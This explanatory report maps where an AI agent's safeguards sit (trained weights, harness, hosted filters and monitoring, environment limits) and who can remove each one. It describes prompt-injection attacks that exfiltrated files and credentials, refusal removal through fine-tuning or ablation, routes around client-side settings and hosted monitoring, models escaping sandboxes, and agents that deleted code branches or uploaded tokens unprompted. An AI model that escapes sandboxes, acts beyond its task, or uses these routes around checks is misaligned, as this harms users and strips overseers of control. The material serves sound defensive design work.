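# Safeguards in an AI agent's harness and in its model weights: who can remove them and where to put them

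## How an AI agent is built and what counts as a safeguard

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can work through a task in many steps and act on files, websites or other programs. A chatbot only returns text to a person, but some of an agent's text consists of requests for action, which the software around the model carries out. Engineers call this software the harness. Companies sell agents that write and test code, do research, manage email and handle paperwork.

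A safeguard for an AI agent is anything that blocks a harmful or unwanted action or makes it less likely. Some safeguards come from the model's training, some from the harness, and some from the machines and services that the agent works with. Different people control each of these, so a safeguard's location affects who can remove it.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a short structured request to run a named tool with particular inputs. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.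 This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

The model outputs text requesting actions such as opening a file or sending an email, but never performs them itself. The harness can check, hold or refuse each request. The model also keeps no memory between calls, at least through the interface described in Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026), so the harness has to resend the history, instructions and tool descriptions every time. The operator, the person or organisation that runs and configures the harness, therefore has considerable control over what the model sees and what its requests can do.

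*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, and submit the expense. It might first call a tool to get a photo, which the harness fetches and adds to the prompt. It might later call a tool to record a taxi fare in the expense system, and the harness adds the confirmation to the prompt. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The harness adds that message too, but the prompt doesn't include the amount of the cap. The model next outputs a question asking the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the harness reads the file and adds the policy text to the prompt for the next attempt.

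Two safeguards worked in that story without needing a check in the harness. The expense system enforced the cap, and training made the model more likely to ask a question than to guess.

### What each component contributes

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model's weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. In an agent that files expenses, the weights give the model both the ability to read a crumpled receipt and the inclination to stop and ask. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop, gives the model its instructions and tools, and checks its actions. It might flag any expense over a hundred dollars, or never submit one until the user confirms. Tools are the services the model can use. Without a tool for the expense system, the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the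 agent runs and what it can reach from there. An agent on a company laptop inside the company network can reach more than the same agent on a personal phone.

Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides the parts of an agent slightly differently. Liu counts the handling of tools as part of the harness, reserves "environment" for the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and adds a "platform", the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. For placing safeguards, the important distinction is which system enforces them. A harness-level safeguard is a rule, prompt, approval step or filter that the harness applies. An environment limit is a restriction on files, network or credentials that the system on which the agent runs enforces. A hosted-service safeguard is a filter or account rule on the model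 provider's own servers, and Anthropic's four categories don't include a separate one for it.

A tool's design affects how much the harness can check. Anthropic points out that a general command-line tool gives the harness a string of text, which has the same format whether the command lists a folder or wires money. A dedicated tool for submitting expenses has a labelled field for the amount, which a check can read. A safeguard may also cover only some tools. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

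### Why trained caution is a tendency

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, or pieces of words, and picks among them. Training adjusts the model's weights so that some continuations become more probable. To produce refusals, developers train the model on harmful requests and reinforce responses that decline them. Much of this happens through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. Developers train agents to be cautious in a similar way. Anthropic builds ambiguous training scenarios and reinforces pausing rather than making assumptions. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is consistent with the training having worked, but the comparison doesn't include a model without this training.

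A weight-level safeguard is safe behaviour produced by training. Training makes the agent more likely to ask first or refuse, but the weights contain no readable line such as "confirm before submitting".

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, running each request under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different verdicts across those runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, 5–12% did, partly because of quirks in hardware arithmetic and mistakes by the model that graded the answers. These figures include changes from refusal to a partial answer, so they are not rates of full compliance. The models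 were also far smaller than those in leading commercial agents, which may well be more consistent. Requests about copyrighted text accounted for a lot of the variation, while the 15 prompts about self-harm got nearly the same verdict every time.

Trained behaviour varies, but it also extends to cases that nobody wrote a rule for. In the receipts example, the model asked when it knew there was a cap but not what the cap was, although no rule covered that situation.

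Copying a model's weights also copies its trained tendencies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, so anyone who downloads it gets its trained caution and can also train that caution away.

### A rule in code

Suppose the harness contains a line of code that blocks any submission for more than $100. The code blocks the submission whether the model has misunderstood the task, been redirected by a hidden instruction, or has an excellent reason to exceed the limit. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes written instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the harness enforces regardless of those instructions.

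A coded check guarantees the same result only for the same input. If the model misreads $480 as $48 and sends that figure to the check, the check accepts it. The system in *NOMOS* (2026) addresses part of this problem by compiling written policies into coded gates, whose decisions depend on tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's claims. The gates run in microseconds without calling any model.

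A safeguard can also miss some of the ways an agent could take the same action. A rule that matches the text of a command stops the form its author had in mind, but the same program can often be run with a command written differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points to sandboxing for stronger protection. In the receipts case, a limit on the expense tool doesn't apply when the agent can reach the expense website through a browser.

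Somebody also has to turn the policy into code. That takes a minute for a rule like "no single expense above $100", but plenty of company policy is more like "nothing extravagant", which has no obvious translation into code.

### Instructions, approval steps and filters

Harness-level safeguards come as written instructions to the model, as approval steps that put a person in the way, and as automatic filters. People often speak of all of them as "the guardrails", which hides a large difference in how they fail. Here is one rule, that the agent must not file an expense over $100 unchecked, in several forms:

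| Form of the rule | What happens to a $240 hotel charge | Does it need the agent's model to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The prompt tells the model to ask first, and usually it does | Yes |
| Approval step | The harness holds the call and shows it to the employee | No, but it needs the employee to look |
| Coded filter | Code compares 240 with 100 and blocks the call | No, but it needs the right amount |
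| Model-based filter | A second model judges the call against the policy | No, but it needs the second model to judge well |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for policies that exist only as prompt text, and recommends against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism is available.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a policy written in the prompt restrains an agent. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy with a tool it was allowed to use, for example by making a transfer above a set limit. With no policy in the prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in 98.5% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to 14.77%. Some of the drop is an artefact, since the researchers built the test cases from calls that an agent without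 the policy had already made, so the starting figure was bound to be near 100%. The second figure is more informative, as it shows that a strong model with the policy in its prompt still broke it about one time in seven under hostile requests. The agent also refused around 9% of legitimate requests.

Instructions also share the prompt with everything else the agent reads. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in that content to redirect the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Small print on a scanned receipt could also carry such instructions. Prompts have labels that rank their parts, and in Codex a system message outranks a user's, but a model's tendency to follow this ranking comes from training.

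An approval step works without the model's cooperation only if code enforces the pause. "Make a plan and wait for my approval" is only an instruction to the model, and Liu describes agents that produced the plan and then went ahead on their own. When the harness holds the call until a person approves it, the safeguard depends on how carefully that person checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic filter caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that this result favours, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%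 after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they seem to engage more when the decision is bigger.

Automatic filters check every action they cover without human supervision. Some are plain code. Claude Code, for example, lets operators attach "hooks", small programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, for instance to block edits to protected files. Other filters are models. The one described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block an action. The harness first removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the filter, and tool results, because they could contain injected instructions. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real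 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the team examined, the filter had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader consent than it was.

A model-based filter also relies on a trained tendency, but in a second model. It still helps, because a hostile request has to get past both models, and an operator can train the second one just for filtering. Shang and colleagues trained such a filter, and 8.22% of the attacks got through, compared with 14.77% when the agent policed itself. They add that operators can use coded checks directly where complete ones exist.

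### What removal means

To remove a safeguard is to delete it, to switch it off, or to replace the component that holds it.

A safeguard in a harness can sometimes be deleted by removing a sentence from an instruction file. In an open harness such as OpenAI's Codex, whose source code anyone may read, change and run, the code that performs a check can also be removed. A safeguard in the weights has no separate line to delete, so the equivalent is to make refusals rare by fine-tuning the model or by refusal ablation, which directly changes a model's weights or internal activity to stop it refusing.

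Switching off a safeguard leaves it in place but idle, and the maker often provides a setting for doing so. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated environments and which administrators can forbid. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Another setting disables hooks, but hooks that an organisation installs centrally keep running unless the central settings disable them too.

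Replacing the model or the harness can remove a safeguard without anyone editing it, which makes the loss easy to overlook. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any compatible model service. An operator who switches it to a different model keeps the harness's checks but loses whatever caution the old model had learned. Moving the old model into a different harness preserves that caution but loses the original harness's checks.

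A removed safeguard stays gone until somebody puts it back, so getting past a safeguard once is not removal. For example, an injected instruction that works once leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the model may refuse the same instruction the next time.

Developers can also remove a safeguard without bad intent. Anthropic advises them to prune their harnesses as models improve, and describes a workaround for one model's habit of finishing long tasks too early. The next model lacked the habit, so the workaround was no longer needed. In a source file, deleting an outdated workaround can look the same as deleting a safeguard.

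## Listing an agent's safeguards and who can switch each one off

An inventory of an agent's safeguards has one row per safeguard, which records what the safeguard checks, whose machine it runs on, who can change that machine, and whether anyone else would notice the change. Where a safeguard runs largely determines who can switch it off, because whoever controls the machine can stop the safeguard, no matter who wrote it.

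A company's administrators can write rules for Claude Code in a web console, for instance that the agent may never read files containing passwords. Anthropic's servers store the rules and send them to every developer's laptop, where the local copy of Claude Code enforces them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The rules don't apply to a developer who runs a modified copy of the program, signs in with an account outside the company, or connects the program to another model provider. On a laptop that the company doesn't manage, none of these steps requires administrator rights.

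### Filling in a row

Following one action from the user's request to its effect shows which safeguards apply to it. For a hotel charge that an agent files as an expense, the list starts with the instructions that the harness puts in the prompt. Next come any filters on the provider's servers, the model's trained caution, and the harness's permission rules and approval steps. The list ends with the limits on files, network and credentials, and any limit in the expense system itself. Many safeguards cover only some tools, so an action that uses a different tool needs its own list.

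Each safeguard's entry should specify exactly what the safeguard checks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack, reported by outsiders, on Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that could connect only to approved network addresses. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list, as it had to be for the product to work. The entry for this safeguard should therefore be "checks the destination address", since "stops data leaving" would be wrong.

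Anthropic's repair also shows that a check's location affects what it can detect. The company added a check inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying the session's own token. Its servers couldn't have filtered these requests because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program.

The list should also include accidents that can switch a safeguard off. Codex fetches a company's central rules when a user signs in, and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes this as "best-effort". If the fetch fails and the laptop has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without those rules. Claude Code does much the same by default, although a company can set it to exit instead. Even when the fetch works, a first Claude Code session can start shortly before the rules arrive.

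One policy can also override another. When a company sends rules to Claude Code from the console and also installs a policy on the laptop, Claude Code by default uses the console's rules and ignores most of the laptop's. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the program gives no warning, though a status command lists the sources it skipped. An administrator who adds one harmless rule in the console could therefore switch off a long list of restrictions on the laptops. A newer setting merges the sources.

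The last entry names the person who would notice a change and the record that would show it. Anthropic's audit log records changes made in the console, including the account, the device, and the old and new values. Local activity is recorded less completely. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* says that Anthropic's Compliance API, a feed of records for administrators, doesn't include every tool call or file access in Claude Code. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's equivalent doesn't cover Codex on a user's own computer at all. Both sources are minor, but they give a company good reason to collect its own logs from its laptops.

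Adding one safeguard can make it harder to notice the loss of another. The virtual machine that isolates Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The parties who can change a safeguard

The model developer trains the weights, which determines how cautious the model is at release. A developer that also serves the model to customers runs filters on its servers and can suspend accounts.

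The hosting provider may be a different company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their own cloud services, with different safeguards. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that checks images customers send to Claude for suspected child sexual abuse material, but doesn't check what the model returns. On Amazon's Bedrock service, human reviewers can't yet examine automated safety flags, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The safeguards therefore need to be listed again when the host changes, even if the model and harness stay the same.

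The harness author writes the checks, chooses their default settings and can change both in an update. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let outsiders' code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened a code project that a stranger had prepared, and a program named in the project's settings ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic changed the harness to wait for the user's answer. Updates only help users who install them, and copies of Claude Code that predate the central rules never fetch those rules.

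The operator is often an organisation, whose members have different powers. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the organisation's settings above all others, including those a user chooses for one session and those stored with a project. An administrator can also install the organisation's settings through device-management software, so that the laptop's operating system protects them from changes by the developer. Anthropic considers this stronger protection than sending the settings from its servers. On a personal laptop, the administrator and the developer are usually the same person, so the ranking doesn't prevent the owner from changing any of the settings.

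The end user, who gives the agent its tasks, may also be able to switch off some safeguards. Codex has requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which return at the next start. When OpenAI's hosted monitoring pauses an agent as a precaution, OpenAI sometimes lets the user read the findings and allow the work to continue, with the monitoring still active.

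The agent itself belongs on the list if it can write to the files that hold its own settings. Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path and normally asks permission before the agent writes there. Anthropic warns that the mode that skips permission prompts also skips this one. An operator who chose that mode to save time may thus have given the agent access to its other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores settings in a project's file that would change the model provider or redirect the activity logs. An agent that can edit only that file can't use it to do either, but the user's own settings file can still change both.

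The agent's row matters because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. In Cowork, two of the six isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's operating system and would keep working even if the agent took full control of that system, but the other four might not.

### Hosted-service safeguards as a separate layer

A closed model's weights and the provider's filters are separate, though they may sit in the same data centre and a refusal from either can look to a customer like the model refusing. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company runs safety checks on its own models, including every fine-tuned version, so the checks remain even after a customer's fine-tuning changes the weights.

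A harness's records can show whether a safety classifier (a model-based filter) or the model itself refused a request. When a classifier declines a request to one of several recent Claude models, the response has the stop reason "refusal" and includes the policy area. A refusal that comes from training is ordinary text in the model's answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that another Claude model will usually answer a request that the classifier declined, so an inventory needs a row for each model the harness may call.

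The operator can't edit a hosted filter because it runs on somebody else's machine. An operator whose legitimate security work keeps triggering Anthropic's filters can apply for looser ones, but Anthropic decides whether to grant them and may later narrow or withdraw the grant. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily revoke an account's access to its most capable cybersecurity models if traffic looks enough like attempted hacking. If an organisation hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke access for the whole organisation, so one user's conduct could stop the agent for everybody.

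Some hosted safeguards still depend on the weights. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's request. The operator can't delete this addition, but its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions.

The harness also affects how much a hosted safeguard can do. OpenAI monitors agents for misaligned behaviour, but the coverage varies with the API, the interface through which the harness calls the model:

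| How the harness calls OpenAI's model | What the monitoring can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with features that link each request to the earlier conversation | Detect a problem and block further work |
| Responses API, without those features | Send alerts if the developer has set them up, but not stop the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, though OpenAI's other safety checks still apply |

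A harness author can move an agent outside the monitoring's coverage without changing the monitoring itself, perhaps for convenience. Even a provider with full monitoring coverage doesn't control what happens on the operator's side. OpenAI treats the Codex sandbox and an application's review of tool calls as separate from its hosted cybersecurity checks. It tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to review each proposed call and to block it if the review isn't available.

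Safeguards can also differ between products from one provider. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that ChatGPT, Codex and the API all have extra automated checks, but OpenAI also notes that the cybersecurity safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex. A row based on one product's documentation may therefore be wrong for another product.

An inventory can also miss hosted safeguards that the provider never disclosed. Anthropic at first downgraded some requests to Claude Fable 5 without telling the user, to limit the model's use for developing frontier language models. After criticism, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. Before that change, an operator could have blamed the harness for a poor answer that the provider's safeguard had caused. Operators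 can't inspect a provider's servers, so the hosted rows rely on documentation and on responses that the provider chooses to label.

### Three arrangements

A Claude model running in Claude Code on a company laptop is a closed model in its maker's harness. Anthropic supplies everything except the laptop and the company's rules.

| Safeguard and what it checks | Where it runs | Who can switch it off | Who else would notice |
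|---|---|---|---|
| Trained caution, which bears on everything the model reads | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Customers, if the model behaves differently |
| Safety classifiers, which check requests in certain policy areas | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Customers, if Anthropic tells them |
| Company rules on tool calls, sent from the console | The laptop | The company's account owners, or a developer who gets around the program | Readers of the audit log, for an owner's change; perhaps nobody, for a developer's |
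| Approval prompts, which show tool calls to the user | The laptop | The developer, unless the company forbids it | The company, if it collects logs from the laptop |
| Sandbox, which limits files and network addresses | The laptop | Whoever controls the laptop or the sandbox settings | The company, if it collects logs from the laptop |

Anthropic wrote the software in every row, but the last three safeguards run on a machine it doesn't control. The developer's company can strengthen those three by managing the laptop, which makes the settings harder for the developer to change. On Claude.ai, by contrast, Anthropic runs the code on its own infrastructure and nothing executes on the user's machine.

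Now suppose that another firm's harness calls a closed model through the provider's API.

| Safeguard and what it checks | Where it runs | Who can switch it off | Who else would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained caution, which bears on everything the model reads | The provider's servers | The model developer | The harness author, if behaviour changes |
| Hosted filters and account limits, which check requests and patterns of use | The provider's servers | The developer or the hosting provider, each for its own | The harness author, if the provider reports blocked requests |
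| Hosted monitoring of the agent's behaviour | The provider's servers | The provider; the harness author can also choose an API it doesn't cover | The provider, which receives the calls |
| System prompt, which guides the model but checks nothing | The harness's machine | The harness author and the operator | Perhaps nobody, since the provider has no approved version to compare |
| Approval steps and coded checks on tool calls | The harness's machine | The harness author and the operator | Whoever reads the harness's logs |
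| Environment limits on files, network and credentials | The machine where the tools run | That machine's administrator | Other administrators, if they keep logs |

If an operator moves a Claude model from Claude Code to another firm's harness but keeps the same host, both the model's trained caution and Anthropic's hosted classifiers stay in place.

In the last arrangement, an open-weight model runs in an open harness on the operator's own hardware.

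| Safeguard and what it checks | Where it runs | Who can switch it off | Who else would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained caution, which bears on everything the model reads | The operator's hardware | The operator, by altering the weights | Nobody outside |
| Filter released with the weights, which checks inputs or outputs | The operator's hardware, if installed | The operator | Nobody outside |
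| Hosted-service safeguards | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| System prompt, approval steps and coded checks | The operator's hardware | The operator | Colleagues, if the organisation keeps logs |
| Environment limits on files, network and credentials | The operator's hardware | The operator | Colleagues, if the organisation keeps logs |
| Limits in outside services, such as a cap in an expense system | The service owner's machines | The service owner | Users of the service |

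An operator running an open-weight model controls nearly all of its safeguards, though removing trained caution takes more work than skipping a filter. The developer also can't undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, then restored the earlier version when outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it can't recall the copies.

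"Operator" in that table means whoever controls the hardware, which may exclude most of an organisation's staff. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on a locked server and employees reach it only over the network, the hospital is their hosting provider and they can't remove the filter on that server. The hospital's technicians can remove the filter, and an employee could run another copy of the model elsewhere.

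### Common mistakes and the evidence against them

If a system prompt appears in the harness's record of what it sends to the model, the harness supplied it, and whoever can edit the harness or its settings can delete it. Operators sometimes mistake such a prompt for the provider's control, particularly when the provider wrote it or recommended its wording. The instructions that Anthropic adds on its own servers are an exception, and they wouldn't appear in the harness's record. Wherever it comes from, a system prompt only makes some behaviour more likely, so its row shouldn't read "blocks".

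A filter released alongside open weights does not bind the operator, though a careful operator may want to use it. Developers often publish such filters, but Casper and colleagues call them "trivial for users with access to the model to disable", because each is a separate program that examines text before or after the model handles it. If the weights load and produce answers without the filter running, the filter protects only those who choose to run it. A provider's filter on its own servers may use identical code and still bind customers, because they can reach the model only through it.

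Administrators can also mistake a default for a requirement. PromptArmor gives the example of a company that turns on activity logging for Codex through managed defaults, which users can change mid-session. The company might believe it has logs of every session when it has them only for sessions in which nobody turned logging off. PromptArmor suggests putting a logging hook in the requirements instead. An administrator can check whether a setting is enforced by signing in to a test account as an ordinary user, trying to change the setting and seeing whether the program blocks the change.

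A policy may also not reach every product that seems to share it. Cowork runs on Claude Code but never fetches the rules that a company writes for Claude Code in the console. On a user's own machine, it normally reads the policy installed there instead. An administrator who requires the stricter sandbox, which runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine, could lose the permission rules because the installed policy isn't present in the virtual machine. Administrators can only tell which rules are in force by checking each product. For Claude Code on a laptop, a diagnostic command reports whether the console's rules loaded, whether the fetch failed, or whether the program skipped it and why.

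## Matching each safeguard to the people and failures it can stop

A safeguard stops someone only if that person can't remove it and it checks the action that would cause the harm. A $100 expense cap in the harness stops a careless employee from overspending, but not an administrator who can delete the cap. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from emailing the company's accounts to a stranger, because it checks only spending.

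Anthropic sorts the risks to an agent into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse is too broad for placing safeguards because it covers both malice and carelessness, and it doesn't separate the operator, who can edit the harness, from a customer, who can only type into it. The table below therefore uses five threats. "Someone else's product" means an agent that another person or company operates, such as a shop's customer-service agent.

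| Threat | Weight-level safeguard | Hosted-service safeguard | Harness-level safeguard | Environment limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious operator | Stops many requests, unless the operator holds the weights | Stops some requests, if the model is hosted | No use, since the operator can delete it | No use on the operator's own machines |
| Malicious user of someone else's product | Stops many requests | Stops some requests and may reveal a pattern of abuse | Stops whatever the operator wrote a check for | Restricts what the agent can reach, but not what it writes |
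| Careless user | Makes the agent more likely to ask first | Seldom helps, since the request looks ordinary | Coded checks help, but approval steps need the user's attention | Limits the damage |
| Outsider using prompt injection | Stops most attempts, but may fail if the user passes on the instruction | May flag the hidden instruction | Filters stop many attempts | Stops the harm, unless a permitted route is open |
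| Model that misbehaves unprompted | Has already failed | Monitoring may detect it | Stops it, unless the agent can edit or avoid the check | Stops it, unless the limit has a gap |

A limit in an outside service, such as a bank's cap on transfers, can stop all five, because none of them controls the bank.

### Malicious operators and malicious users

A malicious operator can delete every check in the harness and lift the limits on any machine they own. If the model is hosted, they still can't edit its weights or the provider's filters. OpenAI says it uses trained refusals, safety classifiers, and later work to detect and disrupt abuse to defend against the use of its models for hacking.

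Refusals alone don't stop every harmful request. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused 89% of malicious requests when it had Claude Code's standard tools, and about 94% of harmful tasks in a separate test of computer use. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards that a product may have. The first test did include Claude Code's usual system prompt, which a malicious operator could delete, so the model may refuse such an operator less often.

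Stopping an influence campaign can depend on the model's refusals. In one test, Anthropic gave models simulated social media platforms and told them to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The fully trained models refused. A version of Opus 5 with less training against harm ran the campaign and scored a median of 23.5 out of 32, although Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a lot of human direction. An operator who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning or refusal ablation, leaving no safeguard in the agent to stop the campaign.

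A malicious operator can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one, or get past its safeguards, for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If one model is much cheaper to jailbreak than the rest, the others' stronger safeguards do little to stop an operator who is free to switch.

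A malicious user of someone else's product can't edit any layer, but some layers may not block what that user is trying to do. For example, if a customer asks a shop's agent to write a phishing email, a network rule won't help, because the harm is in the text of the reply. If the same customer asks for other customers' addresses, the best safeguard is credentials that let the agent open only the current customer's record.

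Refusing one request doesn't stop a person from rewording it, so records that link requests to an account help against persistent users. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Anthropic had detected and blocked hackers who tried to use Claude for phishing emails and malicious code and prompted it repeatedly to get around its safeguards. When people reach the model through an operator's product, however, the provider can single out one user only if the operator passes on a separate identifier for each person.

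### Careless users

A careless user can defeat an approval step without editing it, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did when they approved a dangerous command.

The usefulness of an approval step also depends on whether the user can judge the request. Claude Code initially required approval for file changes, commands and network access. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read a command. It expected office workers using Cowork to be much less able to do so, and therefore ran Cowork in a virtual machine, where the agent can reach only the folder the user chooses and any services they connect.

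Environment limits can also reduce the need for approvals. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary without asking. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them, so if a user hastily asks it to clear out duplicates, it can't delete the wrong files.

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic filters, but some return the decision to the user. Claude Code's filter falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. A run of blocks might make the user more alert, or it might annoy them into approving the next action.

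### Outsiders who use prompt injection

An outsider using prompt injection can't edit the agent, so every layer that helps stop the attack is useful. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this threat "agent hijacking".

Models' trained resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers succeeded against the later Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 5–6% with 100 attempts that adjusted to earlier results.

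Anthropic has since dropped that benchmark, because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish them. Its replacement contains 28 scenarios in which a hidden instruction is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unwanted payment. Gray Swan's partners selected 1,130 attacks from a public competition that worked well across models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

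Gray Swan published results for newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of them:

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
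| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, open-weight) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because Gray Swan has moved to a second version of the benchmark. But even within Gray Swan's own results, an operator who replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Nemotron would go from a model that rarely follows hidden instructions to one that nearly always does within 15 attempts. The operator would then have to rely almost entirely on the other layers to stop these attacks.

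These tests hide the instruction in content that the agent reads. In a February 2026 exercise on its own staff, Anthropic tried delivering the instruction through the user instead. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt, with a friendly request to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

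The 24 runs all used one well-made prompt, so they don't give a success rate for phishing in general. Good scores on tests of hidden instructions offer little protection here because Claude's training and Anthropic's filters distinguish what the user wants from what a stranger wants, and the user had supplied this instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely a network rule that blocks the upload and a file restriction that keeps the credentials out of reach. Staff later posted the working prompt in an internal Slack discussion, and somebody noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

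The user may not notice an attack afterwards either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that people tend to read only an agent's final answer, which an attacker can make look normal. The competition behind the paper rewarded attacks that stayed hidden in this way. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model was vulnerable to some of them.

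Environment limits can stop an attack that nobody recognises. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, the agent can't leak them, no matter who wrote the instruction. These limits fail when the attacker finds a permitted route. For example, Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own approved address.

### Models that misbehave unprompted

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code project, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database.

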